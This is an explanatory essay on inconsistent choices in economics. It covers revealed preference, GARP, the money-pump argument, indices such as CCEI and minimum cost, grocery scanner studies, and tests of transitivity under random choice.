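# Inconsistent choices and life outcomes: what incoherence costs people

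## What counts as an inconsistent choice, and what it could cost

In economics and decision theory, a person's choices are inconsistent, or incoherent, when no single stable ranking of the options could have produced all of them. Economists and psychologists have recorded such choices many times, in laboratories and in shops. Researchers have done far less work on whether the people who make them end up poorer, sicker or otherwise worse off, partly because many researchers assumed they knew the answer.

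### The basic terms

To *prefer* one option to another is, roughly, to consider it more desirable or more worth choosing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). A commuter who thinks the bus is a better way to get to work than a taxi prefers the bus. Most philosophers treat the preference as a judgement that explains the choice. Many economists instead infer the preference from the choice. If the commuter takes the bus when she could have afforded a taxi, they conclude that she prefers the bus. This inference is called *revealed preference*, and much of the measurement in this area depends on it.

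A *utility function* puts numbers on a ranking. Suppose someone would rather holiday in Cardiff than in Bangkok, and in Bangkok than in Amsterdam. Any three numbers will do if Cardiff gets the highest and Amsterdam the lowest, so 3, 2 and 1 work as well as 500, 11 and 10. She doesn't need to think about numbers herself. Saying that she maximises utility only means that she picks the place she ranks highest among those she can afford. For a finite set of options, such numbers exist exactly when her preferences are complete (she can compare any two options) and transitive.

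*Transitivity* means that someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a coffee drinker who breaks this rule for sensible reasons. When she cannot taste a difference, she prefers less sugar. She cannot taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, so she prefers one to two and two to three. But she can taste the difference between one and three, and she has a sweet tooth, so she prefers three to one. Her preferences form a cycle, and no utility function fits them because the number for one lump would have to be larger than itself.

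One option *dominates* another if it leaves the chooser at least as well off in every circumstance and better off in some. If two credit cards differ only in their interest rate, using the one with the higher rate is a dominated choice, because it never leaves the borrower better off and costs her more when she carries a balance.

A *framing effect* occurs when people choose differently because the same options are described differently. Latest Thinking's *Does Logically Incoherent Decision-Making Really Have Negative Consequences?* gives the example of a patient who reacts differently when doctors say an operation has a 90% success rate than when they say it has a 10% failure rate.

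The coffee drinker and the patient are easy cases because we are told what they think, but an observer can also find an inconsistency from till receipts alone. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (Aguiar, Hjertstrand and colleagues, 2020) gives a numerical example, restated here with bread and cheese. In the first week a loaf costs 1 and a cheese costs 2, and a shopper spends 6 on six loaves. She could have bought two cheeses for 4 and spent the remaining 2 on two loaves. If she always prefers more food to less, she must therefore prefer six loaves to two cheeses. In the second week cheese rises to 3 while bread stays at 1, and she spends her 6 on two cheeses, although she could have bought six loaves for the same amount. No fixed ranking would lead her to make both purchases. For longer records, economists use the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP),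 which extends this comparison to chains of purchases.

### How inconsistency differs from bad judgement

The bread-and-cheese test takes at least two choices, and it involves no view about what the shopper ought to eat. In *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?*, Crawford and Pless (2026) set aside decisions that an economist or policy-maker might think unwise, and look only for people who fail to follow their own preferences. A man who spends every spare pound on lottery tickets, year after year, may be unwise but still consistent.

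A person can also be misinformed but perfectly consistent. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, compare two people's beliefs about AIDS. The first is 99% sure that HIV does not cause it and gives a 1% chance that it does. These beliefs are coherent because the probabilities add up to 100%. The second is 99.9% sure that HIV is the cause and gives a 1% chance that it is not, which is incoherent because the total is 100.9%. Only the second person would support antiretroviral treatment. Arkes and colleagues cite an estimate that a belief like the first person's, held by the South African government under Mbeki, led to about 330,000 deaths.

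There is also a little evidence from outside invented cases that people with more consistent beliefs are not necessarily more accurate. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016), in *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*, asked economists about the PSA test for prostate cancer and found no link between inconsistent beliefs and inaccurate ones. Arkes and colleagues report that the correlation in this survey of 125 academics was zero and that the most consistent economist held the least accurate beliefs. This is one small survey on one medical test, so it is only weak evidence about other beliefs.

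Consistent people can even choose dominated options. In an experiment reported in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) had people divide points between two accounts, knowing that the computer would pay out one of them with equal probability. Someone who always puts everything into the first account gets the top consistency score, because her choices perfectly fit a utility function that maximises points in that account. But on some rounds a full allocation buys, say, 50 points in the first account or 100 in the second, so she takes an even chance of 50 when she could have had an even chance of 100. This is dominance in a slightly wider sense than in the credit-card case, since it compares the odds of each prize rather than what happens under each draw, but her choice is hard to see as anything but a mistake. Only 29 of the 1,182 participants behaved almost exactly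 like this. Choi and colleagues still conclude that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for good decision-making.

It is disputed whether rational choices even have to be consistent. Arkes and colleagues use an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a dinner guest is offered a fruit basket with one apple left and politely takes nothing. He would have taken an apple if there had been two. On paper, this breaks a standard consistency rule, because an extra apple that he was not going to eat reversed his preference between an apple and nothing. But he followed the same rule of manners in both cases, and an analyst who records only "apple" or "no apple" will wrongly score him as inconsistent. Analysts can make the same mistake with other unusual behaviour if they don't know what the person was trying to do.

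### Why theorists expected inconsistency to be costly

According to the classic money-pump argument, circular preferences are irrational because anyone who has them can be led to lose money through a series of trades that he wants to make. In Gustafsson's example, set in 1955, a university dean has three contracts for a candidate, a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the extra prestige outweighs a small loss of salary, but he prefers C to A because the pay gap is larger. He starts with A and pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and a third $20 to swap B for A. He wanted each swap, but he ends up with the contract he started with and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

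Gustafsson accepts that a candidate who foresees the whole scheme can avoid this version by refusing to play, but describes another version that works because the candidate thinks ahead. The dean announces every offer in advance. The candidate can pay $20 now to keep contract A, which he already has, for good. If he refuses, the dean will offer him B, and if he refuses that, C. If he refuses all three offers, he keeps A for free. The candidate reasons backward from the last offer, where he would take C over A. Refusing B would therefore leave him with C, and he prefers B to C, so he would take B. Refusing the first offer would therefore leave him with B, and he prefers A to B even at a cost of $20. So he pays $20 to keep A, though he could have kept it for free by refusing every offer.

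This argument is hard to fault if one grants its assumptions, but some of them are strong. The LessWrong essay *a confusion about preference orderings* lists several, including that a person's earlier trades do not alter what he wants now. Some defenders of the argument do not much care whether anyone is ever exploited, because they see the hypothetical loss as a symptom of a flaw in the preferences. But what inconsistency costs people depends a good deal on whether anyone actually exploits them.

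Arkes and colleagues reviewed 107 articles and found none that showed a person being continually exploited through circular preferences. They also searched for work on preference reversals, in which a person picks one lottery but puts a higher selling price on the other. Only four of the 1,036 articles tested whether the reversals cost anybody money, and in those four the participants soon made fewer reversals or lost less by them. Few studies had looked for harm, and Arkes and colleagues grant that this lack of evidence does not show there is none.

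Inconsistent choices can also waste money without anyone exploiting them. If the shopper's second week shows what she really likes, then two cheeses are at least as good to her as six loaves. She could have bought the cheeses for 4 in the first week but spent 6, so by her own standards she wasted a third of her budget. Economists mostly try to measure this kind of loss.

How much inconsistency harms people matters to theorists of artificial agents because some of them base a forecast on the money pump. They predict that, because inconsistency wastes resources, training and competition will remove it from capable machines, which will then behave as if they maximised a utility function. Humans are the best-studied capable agents who choose inconsistently. If inconsistency does them little harm, the forecast has less support.

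### Three kinds of evidence

*Experiments with budgets* are the cleanest way to measure consistency itself. Choi and colleagues gave 25 problems to each participant in an online panel that represents Dutch-speaking households. In each problem, participants split points between two accounts at an exchange rate that changed from round to round, and at the end the computer paid out one round at €0.25 a point. Everybody knew the odds and the prices, so differences in information or outside constraints cannot explain why some people's choices fit a ranking and others' do not. Differences in taste cannot explain it either, because a consistent ranking can reflect any taste. The weakness of these experiments is that they are far from ordinary life. Participants could win at most €25, some errors are slips in arithmetic or execution, and a person who is careless with a stake of that size may be careful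 with a mortgage.

Psychologists more often use *test batteries*, sets of short problems that each test a rule of good reasoning. One item might describe the same choice twice in different words to see whether the answer changes. The total score is a measure of *decision-making competence*. A battery covers many rules in one sitting, and researchers can compare the score with a person's history of debts or arrests, but it does not measure the loss from any mistake. A high score also requires some of the skills that intelligence tests measure, so when scores are linked to outcomes, it is hard to know whether the link is with coherence or with intelligence. In a study by Parker and Fischhoff, people with poor scores also took more harmful risks, but Arkes and colleagues object that the study did not relate violations of coherence to worse results in the same area of life.

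*Choices in real markets* have the right stakes. The best company or government records are complete enough to prove that someone made a dominated choice; Choi and colleagues cite work by Agarwal and co-authors on the use of credit. But such records cover only a few credit cards or one form of saving, so researchers cannot tell from them whether a borrower who made a dominated choice has a general difficulty with decisions or had one bad month.

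Scanner data, which record what households buy and at what price, cover far more purchases but are much harder to interpret. Crawford and Pless analysed a year of barcode records from 1,664 Danish households and put the average cost of poor decisions at almost half the day-to-day consumption budget. An estimate that large deserves some suspicion. The records include a price only when the household buys the product, so about 98% of the prices needed for a full comparison are missing, and any estimate of waste depends on how the analyst handles them. Tastes also change with the seasons and with who is home for dinner, and in purchase records those changes can look just like inconsistency.

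### Four explanations for a link

Choi and colleagues found that households had 15 to 19 percent more wealth when the person managing their finances was one standard deviation more consistent. There are four possible explanations for a result like this, and more than one may be true.

Choi and colleagues favour the explanation that inconsistency itself reduces people's wealth. Wealth results from many decisions over many years, so someone who wastes a little on each will fall behind. If they are right, making people more consistent should eventually make them better off.

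Poor circumstances may instead cause the inconsistency. Someone who is worrying about the rent has less attention for comparing prices. If so, giving people money should improve their choices. The evidence is mixed. Crawford and Pless found that households reporting stress or anxiety made more consistent purchases than households in similar material circumstances that reported neither, perhaps because worried shoppers watch prices more closely. But this was a correlation in one country, so it does not settle whether poor circumstances cause inconsistent choices.

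A third factor might drive both consistent choices and better life outcomes. Cognitive ability is the most obvious candidate, since it could help people with both the experiment's budget lines and their careers, even if consistency itself had no effect. Researchers usually adjust for other characteristics to see whether the link shrinks. Choi and colleagues added several measures of income and found that the link barely changed, which suggests that income doesn't explain it. But adjustment can't rule out factors that were measured poorly or not at all.

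Finally, the score may not measure what it is supposed to measure. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) scored 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain twice, once on 24 months of meat and vegetable purchases and once on 22 investment decisions in an experiment much like the Dutch one. The two scores were uncorrelated on every index they tried. In a second group of 302 customers, scores on three different experimental tasks agreed moderately well, so the experiments measure something stable, but apparently not a general ability that people also use when they shop. Aguiar and colleagues note another problem with the supermarket score, which is that a household can make circular choices because its members want different things. If three people with perfectly consistent tastes decide what to buy by majority vote, their choices can be circular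 like the coffee drinker's. Errors of this sort add noise, which can hide real harm from inconsistency. They can also make inconsistency look harmful when it isn't, if large families both look less consistent and have less money to save.

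## Scoring how far choices depart from utility maximisation

In a long record of choices, most people break GARP at least once. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analysed 50 investment decisions by each of 154 people, and only 20 people passed. A pass-or-fail result doesn't separate someone who slipped once from someone who wastes money every week, so economists have devised several scores for how badly a person fails, all based on the same idea of what a purchase reveals.

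### What GARP requires

Suppose apples cost 2 and pears cost 1 on Monday, and a shopper buys four apples and two pears. On Tuesday apples cost 1 and pears cost 2, and she buys two apples and four pears. She spends 10 each day and buys more of the more expensive fruit both times. But on each day she could have bought the other day's basket for 8.

If a shopper buys basket $x^i$ at prices $p^i$ when basket $x^j$ would have cost no more ($p^i \cdot x^i \geq p^i \cdot x^j$), then $x^i$ is *directly revealed preferred* to $x^j$. The preference is strict if $x^j$ would have cost less, because she could have bought it and had money left over. A basket is *indirectly revealed preferred* to another if a chain of direct preferences connects them. If she bought A when she could have afforded B, and B when she could have afforded C, then A is indirectly revealed preferred to C, even if she never had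 a choice between A and C.

GARP requires that if one basket is revealed preferred to a second, directly or through a chain, the second is not directly and strictly revealed preferred to the first. The fruit shopper breaks this rule with two purchases, because each basket is strictly revealed preferred to the other.

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some well-behaved utility function fits all of them. As in the sugar-lump example, no utility function can fit preferences that run in a circle. If there are no circles, it is always possible to construct a utility function that fits, and Choi and colleagues note that it can be continuous, increasing and concave (roughly, each extra unit adds no more than the one before). Economists can therefore test for consistency without guessing what anyone's utility function looks like.

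Long chains matter less in practice than the coffee drinker's cycle might suggest. In Dembo and colleagues' data, everyone who broke GARP had at least one pair of choices that directly contradicted each other, like the fruit shopper's. When Crawford and Pless scored Danish households with and without the chains, the two scores differed in only 7.7% of calculations on average.

### Four scores for one mistake

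The simplest score is a count of the circles, but one odd choice can create a huge number of them. Half of the people in Dembo and colleagues' data had ten circles or fewer, while a tenth had more than 100,000. A count also ignores how much money each circle wastes. Most researchers therefore use one of four other scores.

The *Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (CCEI), also due to Afriat, is the highest efficiency level at which all of a person's violations disappear. At an efficiency level of 0.9, an analyst infers a preference only if the rejected basket would have cost no more than 90% of what the shopper spent. Each of the fruit shopper's rejected baskets would have cost 80% of her budget, so both preferences are strict at every level above 0.8, and her CCEI is 0.8. Chen and colleagues explain that a CCEI of 0.95 means there is a utility function on which the person prefers each chosen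 bundle to anything more than 5% cheaper.

The *Houtman-Maks index* is the largest share of a person's choices that are consistent with each other. The fruit shopper's choices on her two days conflict, so only one of the two can be kept and she scores 0.5. The index doesn't measure how much money is involved.

Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The money pump as a measure of revealed preference violations*, proposed the *money pump index*, the share of spending that a trader could extract from the shopper. The trader buys Tuesday's basket for 8 at Monday's prices and Monday's basket for 8 at Tuesday's prices. He then sells her each basket for 10 on the day she wants it. He makes 4 on her total spending of 20, so the index is 20%. The trade is hypothetical, since he would have to buy Monday's basket on Tuesday and sell it to her on Monday. A longer record contains many circles, and researchers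 usually report the average index over them.

*Measuring Rationality with the Minimum Cost of Revealed Preference Violations* (Dean and Martin, 2016) introduced the *minimum cost index*. An analyst deletes revealed preferences until no circle is left, counting each deletion as the amount the shopper could have saved by buying the other basket. The index is the smallest total that removes every circle, divided by the shopper's total spending. Deleting either of the fruit shopper's preferences breaks the circle and counts as 2. She spent 20 in total, so her index is 2/20, or 10%.

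The same two shopping trips therefore score 10% or 20%, depending on the index. She passed up a saving of 2 on each day. The money pump index counts both savings. The minimum cost index counts one, because if she really likes Tuesday's basket better, only Monday's purchase was a mistake. The CCEI shrinks both budgets by the same percentage, although shrinking one would be enough to remove the inconsistency. *Relaxed Optimization* (2020) describes variants, beginning with one by the economist Hal Varian, that let each budget shrink by a different amount. On such a measure, her budget could shrink by 20% on one day and not at all on the other.

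The bread-and-cheese shopper shows how far the scores can diverge. She spent 6 on six loaves when two cheeses would have cost 4. A week later, she spent 6 on two cheeses when six loaves would have cost the same.

| | Apples and pears | Bread and cheese |
|---|---|---|
| CCEI | 0.8 | 1 |
| Houtman-Maks index | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Money pump index | 20% | 17% |
| Minimum cost index | 10% | 0% |

She breaks GARP, but only because her budget in the second week was exactly enough to buy the loaves. If it had been a fraction of a penny smaller, her purchases would not contradict each other. Her CCEI is therefore 1 (strictly, any number below 1 removes the violation). She wasted a third of her money in the first week if she really prefers the cheeses, but almost nothing in the second if she prefers the loaves. The CCEI and the minimum cost index both rest on the assumption that implies less waste.

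This leniency applies only within a single circle. The worst circle alone sets the CCEI, so Choi and colleagues warn that one large violation can lower the score much more than many small ones. For example, someone who makes one terrible choice and 99 perfect ones can score worse than someone who wastes a little every time.

The choice of index affects how people rank much less than it affects the estimated size of their losses. Dean and Martin (2011) compared several indices on the same households in *Testing for Rationality with Consumption Data*, an earlier version of their work, and found rank correlations of at least 0.80 between every pair. But Crawford and Pless put the average efficiency in Dean and Martin's data at 0.99, which would mean a loss of about 1%, while the 2011 version gives an average minimum cost of 0.16%.

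### What a random chooser would score

Some records can't contain a violation, whatever the shopper chooses. If her budget doubles while prices stay the same, nothing she buys with the larger budget was affordable with the smaller one, so her choices can't contradict each other and a perfect score isn't evidence that she is consistent. Economists call a test's ability to detect inconsistent people its *power*, and they usually check it by simulating people who choose at random from the same budgets.

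The scores in the Dutch experiment distinguish real participants from random choosers well. Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 random choosers, whose CCEI averaged 0.659, compared with 0.881 for the real participants. More than half of the participants scored above 0.925, but only about 5% of the simulated choosers did.

Supermarket data are much worse at distinguishing consistent choices from random ones. Dean and Martin studied 977 households in Denver over 24 months, using each month's total purchases of drinks, meals and snacks. The average minimum cost was 0.16%, close to perfect consistency, and the highest was 2.68%. But simulated households that picked at random from the same budgets averaged only 0.45%. The typical household was at the 73rd percentile of its own random simulations, compared with about the 50th if it had chosen at random. Relative prices of such broad categories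 probably don't change enough from month to month for even random choices to produce a high minimum cost.

The comparison also depends on how the random choices are simulated. When Dean and Martin split the same purchases into 38 categories, the random choosers' average cost fell to 0.01% while the real households' was 0.18%, so the real households appeared less rational. This was an artefact of the simulation. Real households bought from about eight categories a month, whereas the simulated ones bought a little of everything, which rarely produces a contradiction. When Dean and Martin based the simulated spending patterns on those of real households, the real households again appeared more rational.

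### Consistent choices that are still dominated

A person can also get a perfect score on a powerful test and still choose badly. Suppose that in a budget experiment a point in the blue account costs 2 and a point in the red account costs 1, and the computer pays out one of the two accounts with equal probability. A participant with 10 to spend buys four blue points and two red ones. She satisfies GARP, because a single decision can't be inconsistent. But she could have had the same even chance of 4 or 2 by buying two blue points and four red ones for 8. Spending the remaining 2 on two more red points would have given her an even chance of 2 or 6, which is better whatever her attitude to risk.

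This violates *first-order stochastic dominance*. One gamble dominates another if, for every amount of money, it gives at least as good a chance of winning that much or more, and a better chance for at least one amount.

Analysts can detect the mistake by adding a mirror image of each decision to the data, with the two prices swapped and the two holdings swapped. Someone who cares only about the money and the odds would make the mirrored choice at the swapped prices, so adding it should not lower their score. For this participant, the mirror image is taking two blue points and four red ones at prices of 1 for blue and 2 for red. The real and mirrored decisions match the fruit shopper's Monday and Tuesday, so her CCEI falls from 1 to 0.8. The participant who always puts everything into the first account has a CCEI of at most 0.5, because in the round where she takes 50 points and could have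 had 100 in the other account, the mirrored choice of 50 points in that other account would have cost her half as much.

The method relies on the two accounts being equally likely to pay. It doesn't apply to grocery shopping, because shoppers can reasonably prefer apples to pears, so scores based on grocery purchases don't capture this kind of mistake.

The people in Dembo and colleagues' data divided their points among three accounts. One had a known one-in-three chance of paying out, and the other two shared the remaining two-thirds in unknown proportions. Of the 20 people who satisfied GARP, only one passed a dominance test that treats the two accounts with unknown chances as interchangeable. Nobody passed a stricter test that treats all three accounts as equally likely to pay out. Most failures were modest, though, since 68.2% of participants scored above 0.9 on the weaker test.

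People do worse as the tests add requirements. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, found that most of their subjects satisfied GARP but the vast majority failed subjective expected utility theory. This theory says that people assign a probability to each event and maximise the average utility of the results. In Dembo and colleagues' data, only 28.6% of subjects scored above 0.9 on a test of it. It is much less clear that people who fail this stricter test lose anything. Taking a dominated gamble is almost certainly a mistake, but someone who avoids bets with unknown odds may just dislike them, and may do so quite consistently. How much inconsistency an economist finds therefore depends partly on which rules she thinks a sensible person has to follow.

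### Why supermarket scores run from 0.99 to 0.51

Crawford and Pless report that Echenique, Lee and Shum's grocery data gave an average efficiency of 0.97. Echenique, Lee and Shum found many violations, but most were small, and once they allowed for errors in the data they could not reject the hypothesis that the shoppers were rational. Dean and Martin's average was 0.99. Crawford and Pless, using daily purchases of individual items in 2015, found 0.51, and they base their claim that households lose almost half the budget on this figure. Their average household shopped on 129 days and spent about 181 kroner each time, so on this reading it lost roughly 11,500 kroner a year.

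The three studies measured different things. The two earlier ones combined purchases into 24 or 26 periods and a few broad categories, while Crawford and Pless kept every shopping day and every barcode separate. They argue that people make their choices at this level and that monthly totals can hide real mistakes. Their argument has some merit, because a shopper who buys the expensive packet on Tuesday and the cheap one on Friday can look sensible in a monthly average.

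But the number of observations affects the CCEI regardless of how good the choices are. Adding a day of shopping can lower the score but never raise it. A record of 24 months has 276 pairs of periods that might contradict each other, and one of 129 days has 8,256. When Dean and Martin moved from monthly to two-week totals, their households' average cost tripled from 0.16% to 0.48%. The households' standing against random choosers hardly changed, which suggests that much of the increase came from having more observations. Crawford and Pless also think the number of observations explains most of the gap between their result and the earlier ones, but they treat it as a gain in power. A random shopper's score on the same data would help distinguish a gain in power from a mechanical fall in the score, but their main text doesn't report one. Their average score is lower than that of Choi and colleagues'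 random choosers, but the two are hard to compare because those choosers faced only 25 budgets.

The missing prices are a bigger problem. When a household didn't buy an item on a given day, Crawford and Pless filled in the price with a random draw from the prices at which people had bought that item on other occasions. They repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the scores. Suppose a household buys only coffee on Monday and only washing powder on Thursday, each for 40 kroner, and that shops sometimes sell each item for 20. If a draw prices washing powder at 20 on Monday and coffee at 20 on Thursday, the household appears to have contradicted itself. Its CCEI in that draw is at most 0.5, however consistent its choices were for the rest of the year. With thousands of pairs of days, a draw will often make at least one pair look inconsistent. Averaging over draws doesn't help much, because the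 worst pair determines the score in each draw.

The draws are probably also biased toward finding mistakes. People often skip an item because it is expensive that day, and the prices they pay include many discounts. A random draw from paid prices will therefore tend to make the rejected basket look cheaper than it was. To measure this bias, one could simulate a household that perfectly maximises a fixed utility function, hide 98% of its prices, and score it by the same method. Crawford and Pless's main text reports no such check.

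The coffee and washing powder example also shows the problem with storage. The household may have run out of coffee on Monday and washing powder on Thursday. Once it has bought washing powder, it has little use for more that week, even at half price. Crawford and Pless reply that their model lets people aim for different levels of utility on different days. Their example is a shopper who buys a big Thanksgiving dinner in November, when food is expensive, and a small meal in December, when it is cheap. She satisfies GARP because the dinner was beyond her December budget. But this example only covers changes in how much a shopper wants, and the score still counts it as a mistake when a full cupboard changes which goods she wants.

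Even if every price were known and tastes never changed, 0.51 would not mean an average loss of 49%, because the worst circle sets the CCEI. Suppose a household spends the same amount on each of 129 shopping days. If it wastes 49% of its budget on two days that contradict each other and chooses perfectly on the other 127, its CCEI is 0.51, but it wastes less than 1% of its spending over the year. Dembo and colleagues describe the same index more carefully, saying that a person loses *up to* the missing fraction of each budget. Crawford and Pless chose the CCEI partly because the other indices take too long to compute on data this detailed, and they note that the indices correlate closely. That means the indices rank households similarly, but the claim about half the budget depends on the amount being right.

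Danish households are therefore unlikely to waste half of what they spend on groceries. The true figure could be well above the 1% to 3% in earlier studies, because monthly totals hide mistakes, but these scores aren't enough to determine it.

### Worried shoppers

Crawford and Pless compared households with each other and found that worried households were more consistent, a result that doesn't depend on the 0.51 being accurate as an amount. They combined 56 survey statements into seven broader measures. Two of these, one of stress and anxiety and one of concern about debt, saving and control of spending, predicted the score after adjustment for age, income, education and household type. A one-unit increase in either went with a CCEI about 0.017 higher.

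Crawford and Pless use this result to defend the score. They argue that low scores wouldn't be related to people's feelings so consistently if they were only an artefact of the data. But an artefact can easily be related to feelings if feelings affect how people shop. A worried household that makes fewer trips or buys the same few things every week has fewer chances to contradict itself. Crawford and Pless decided not to adjust for the number of shopping days or products, because these depend on the household's own circumstances and habits. They report that adjusting for them made little difference, which is somewhat reassuring, but the adjustment doesn't account for discounts or what households already had at home.

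Some other patterns are odd if the score measures how well people manage money in general. Households that had saved for a pension tended to score lower. Before the analysis included measures of worry, richer households also tended to score lower, and education made no difference. Crawford and Pless take this as further evidence that worry matters more than actual circumstances. It could equally mean that richer households buy a wider range of things more often, which lowers their scores under this method. The worry result is best taken as a correlation between worry and a certain pattern of purchases, which may or may not be thriftier.

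### From a score to a loss of welfare

One minus the CCEI can be read as wasted money only if we assume the person's tastes stayed fixed. Polisson and Quah (2024) show in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability* that choices satisfy GARP exactly when they could come from someone who gets the most utility for her money, and also exactly when they could come from someone who spends the least to reach whatever utility she gets. A violation therefore means that no fixed utility function makes every purchase the cheapest way to reach its level of utility. She may have overspent or her tastes may have changed, and her purchases alone can't tell us which. Crawford and Pless acknowledge both interpretations and choose overspending, because prices and quantities are observable and changes in taste are not. This is a good reason for calculating the index, but it is not evidence that tastes stayed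 fixed.

If her tastes did stay fixed, the fruit shopper wasted at least 2 of the 20 she spent, because she could have bought whichever basket she likes better for 2 less on the day she bought the other. She may have wasted far more. If she doesn't care whether she gets apples or pears, she could have bought the same six pieces of fruit each day for 6 by choosing only the cheaper kind. She spent 10 a day, so she wasted 40% of her budget, twice what the CCEI suggests. The score is the same whether she lost 10% or 40%, because two purchases aren't enough to show which tastes she has.

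In *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, Apesteguia and Ballester argue that economists have treated measuring inconsistency and measuring welfare as separate problems, and they propose a *swaps index* that does both. The index finds the ranking of options that comes closest to matching a person's choices, then counts how many options she passed over that rank above the ones she chose. This count measures her loss if the closest ranking is the one she really has. That is plausible when she only slips occasionally, but if she makes the same mistake every time, the closest ranking will include the mistake and the index will show no loss from it.

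The unit of measurement can change the conclusions. Allen and Rehbeck (2019), in *Measuring Rationality*, found that the correlation between consistency and characteristics such as income or education can change sign when the loss is measured in dollars instead of as a percentage of the budget. A rich household that wastes 2% of its budget can lose more money than a poor household that wastes 4%, so which household counts as more wasteful depends on the unit. The problem was smaller in experimental data.

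But even in an experiment, a low score shows only that choices are inconsistent. To measure how much the inconsistency harmed someone, we need separate knowledge of what she wanted, or a choice where the same option is better whatever she wanted, such as one between credit cards with different interest rates.

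## Telling random error from systematic violation

A shopper who occasionally picks up the wrong packet can have the same CCEI as one who always falls for the same misleading offer. The careless shopper will probably choose correctly next time, while the other will lose the same amount again. Researchers can't tell the two apart with any score based on GARP. They need a model of how a sensible person's choices vary, and data rich enough to test it.

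### Why people answer the same question differently

People who face the same choice several times often change their answer. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, sort the explanations into three groups: people make slips, their tastes change, or they vary their answers on purpose. All three can produce choices that look like circular preferences.

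Someone who always ranks tea above coffee and coffee above cocoa, but picks the wrong drink 10% of the time, will sometimes make circular choices. If she chooses once from each pair, a single slip between tea and cocoa creates a circle, which happens in 8.1% of rounds. The opposite circle takes two slips and happens in 0.9% of rounds, so random slips make one circle nine times as common as the other. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, points out that random error can produce this kind of imbalance, which some researchers have treated as evidence of a systematic violation.

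*Random utility* models assume that people choose what they prefer at the time, but that their preferences change. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) give the example of a student who lets his adviser choose where to meet. Two-thirds of the time, she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre. The student doubts her rationality until she explains that she teaches on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, in a different building each day, and always picks whichever of the two places is closer. Her ranking on any one day is transitive, and her choices look circular only when the student combines the days.

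Someone may randomise deliberately because she is unsure how much risk to take. If one lottery looks bad from a cautious point of view and the other from a bold one, a mixture of the two may be tolerable from both. If she compares three lotteries in pairs and tosses a fair coin for each pair, her choices will be circular a quarter of the time.

Agranov and Ortoleva tested these explanations on 80 students in Los Angeles. In their hard questions, students chose between two lotteries, neither of which was clearly better. For example, one lottery paid 38 tokens with a three-in-four chance and 77 otherwise, while the other gave an even chance of 16 or 94, with each token worth five cents. When the repetitions were far apart, 90% of the students changed their answer to at least one question. Later the students faced each question three times in a row, and they knew it would be repeated. If slips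 or changing moods were responsible, most answers should have stayed the same across these repetitions, but 71% of the students still varied theirs. Of these students, 79% said afterwards that they had done it on purpose. Students could also pay a token to have a computer toss a coin for them, and 29% did so at least once. Hardly anyone varied their answers when one lottery was clearly better.

Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that most of the variation was deliberate, but they admit that this assumes tastes stayed fixed during the three repetitions. If tastes can change from one minute to the next, random utility also fits the results. In an experiment designed to separate the explanations, Adeney (*Motivating Mixtures*) found that noisy choice explained most of the mixing and a real liking for mixtures only a small part. But Agranov and Ortoleva (2022), in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*,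 report that people who like to randomise in one kind of decision tend to do so in others, which would be odd if they were just careless. How much of the variation is deliberate remains unsettled. The answer affects how much people lose through inconsistency, because someone who wants a mixture loses nothing by choosing one.

### Testing for circles with repeated choices

The psychologist Amos Tversky ran the classic experiment on circular preferences in 1969. He offered eight people every pair from a set of five gambles, 20 times each, and counted a gamble as preferred if a person chose it most of the time. Some of these majority preferences were circular. But the adviser would fail this test too, just as a family can produce a circle by majority vote even when each member's tastes are consistent.

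Regenwetter and colleagues use a test that she passes. Write $P_{AB}$ for the share of occasions on which someone chooses A over B. If every choice comes from some transitive ranking, then

$$P_{AB} + P_{BC} - P_{AC} \leq 1.$$

This is the *triangle inequality*. Another adviser in the same example shows why it holds. He chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. If his choices came from a mixture of transitive rankings, he would rank A above B and B above C together at least 80% of the time, so he would choose A over C at least that often. He does so only 70% of the time, which makes his total 1.1, more than any such mixture can produce. The total for the adviser who teaches in three buildings is exactly 1.

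Observed shares can break the inequality by chance, so Regenwetter and colleagues also calculated how likely that was. Tversky had chosen his eight participants from 18 because a first round suggested they were prone to circular choices. Six broke at least one triangle inequality, but only one did so by more than chance could easily explain. Among 107 sets of group data from other studies, 12 fell outside the limits, four of them significantly, which is about what one would expect from chance. In a new experiment, 18 unscreened students chose 20 times from each pair in three sets of gambles. Only one student broke the limits significantly, on two of the sets. The test can detect violations, since it rejected 76.6% of simulated data sets drawn from choice patterns outside the limits.

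Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of Tversky's task and found many people whose majority choices were circular in a predictable way. This is evidence that people compare gambles one feature at a time, as Tversky thought, but weaker evidence that their preferences were ever circular, given what happened with the adviser.

The triangle inequality also has a serious weakness, because someone whose preferences are always circular can satisfy it. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, imagines a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A in 66 rounds out of 100, and has the opposite preferences in the other 34. She chooses A over B 66% of the time, B over C 66% and A over C 34%. These rates satisfy the inequality and are almost the same as the blameless adviser's.

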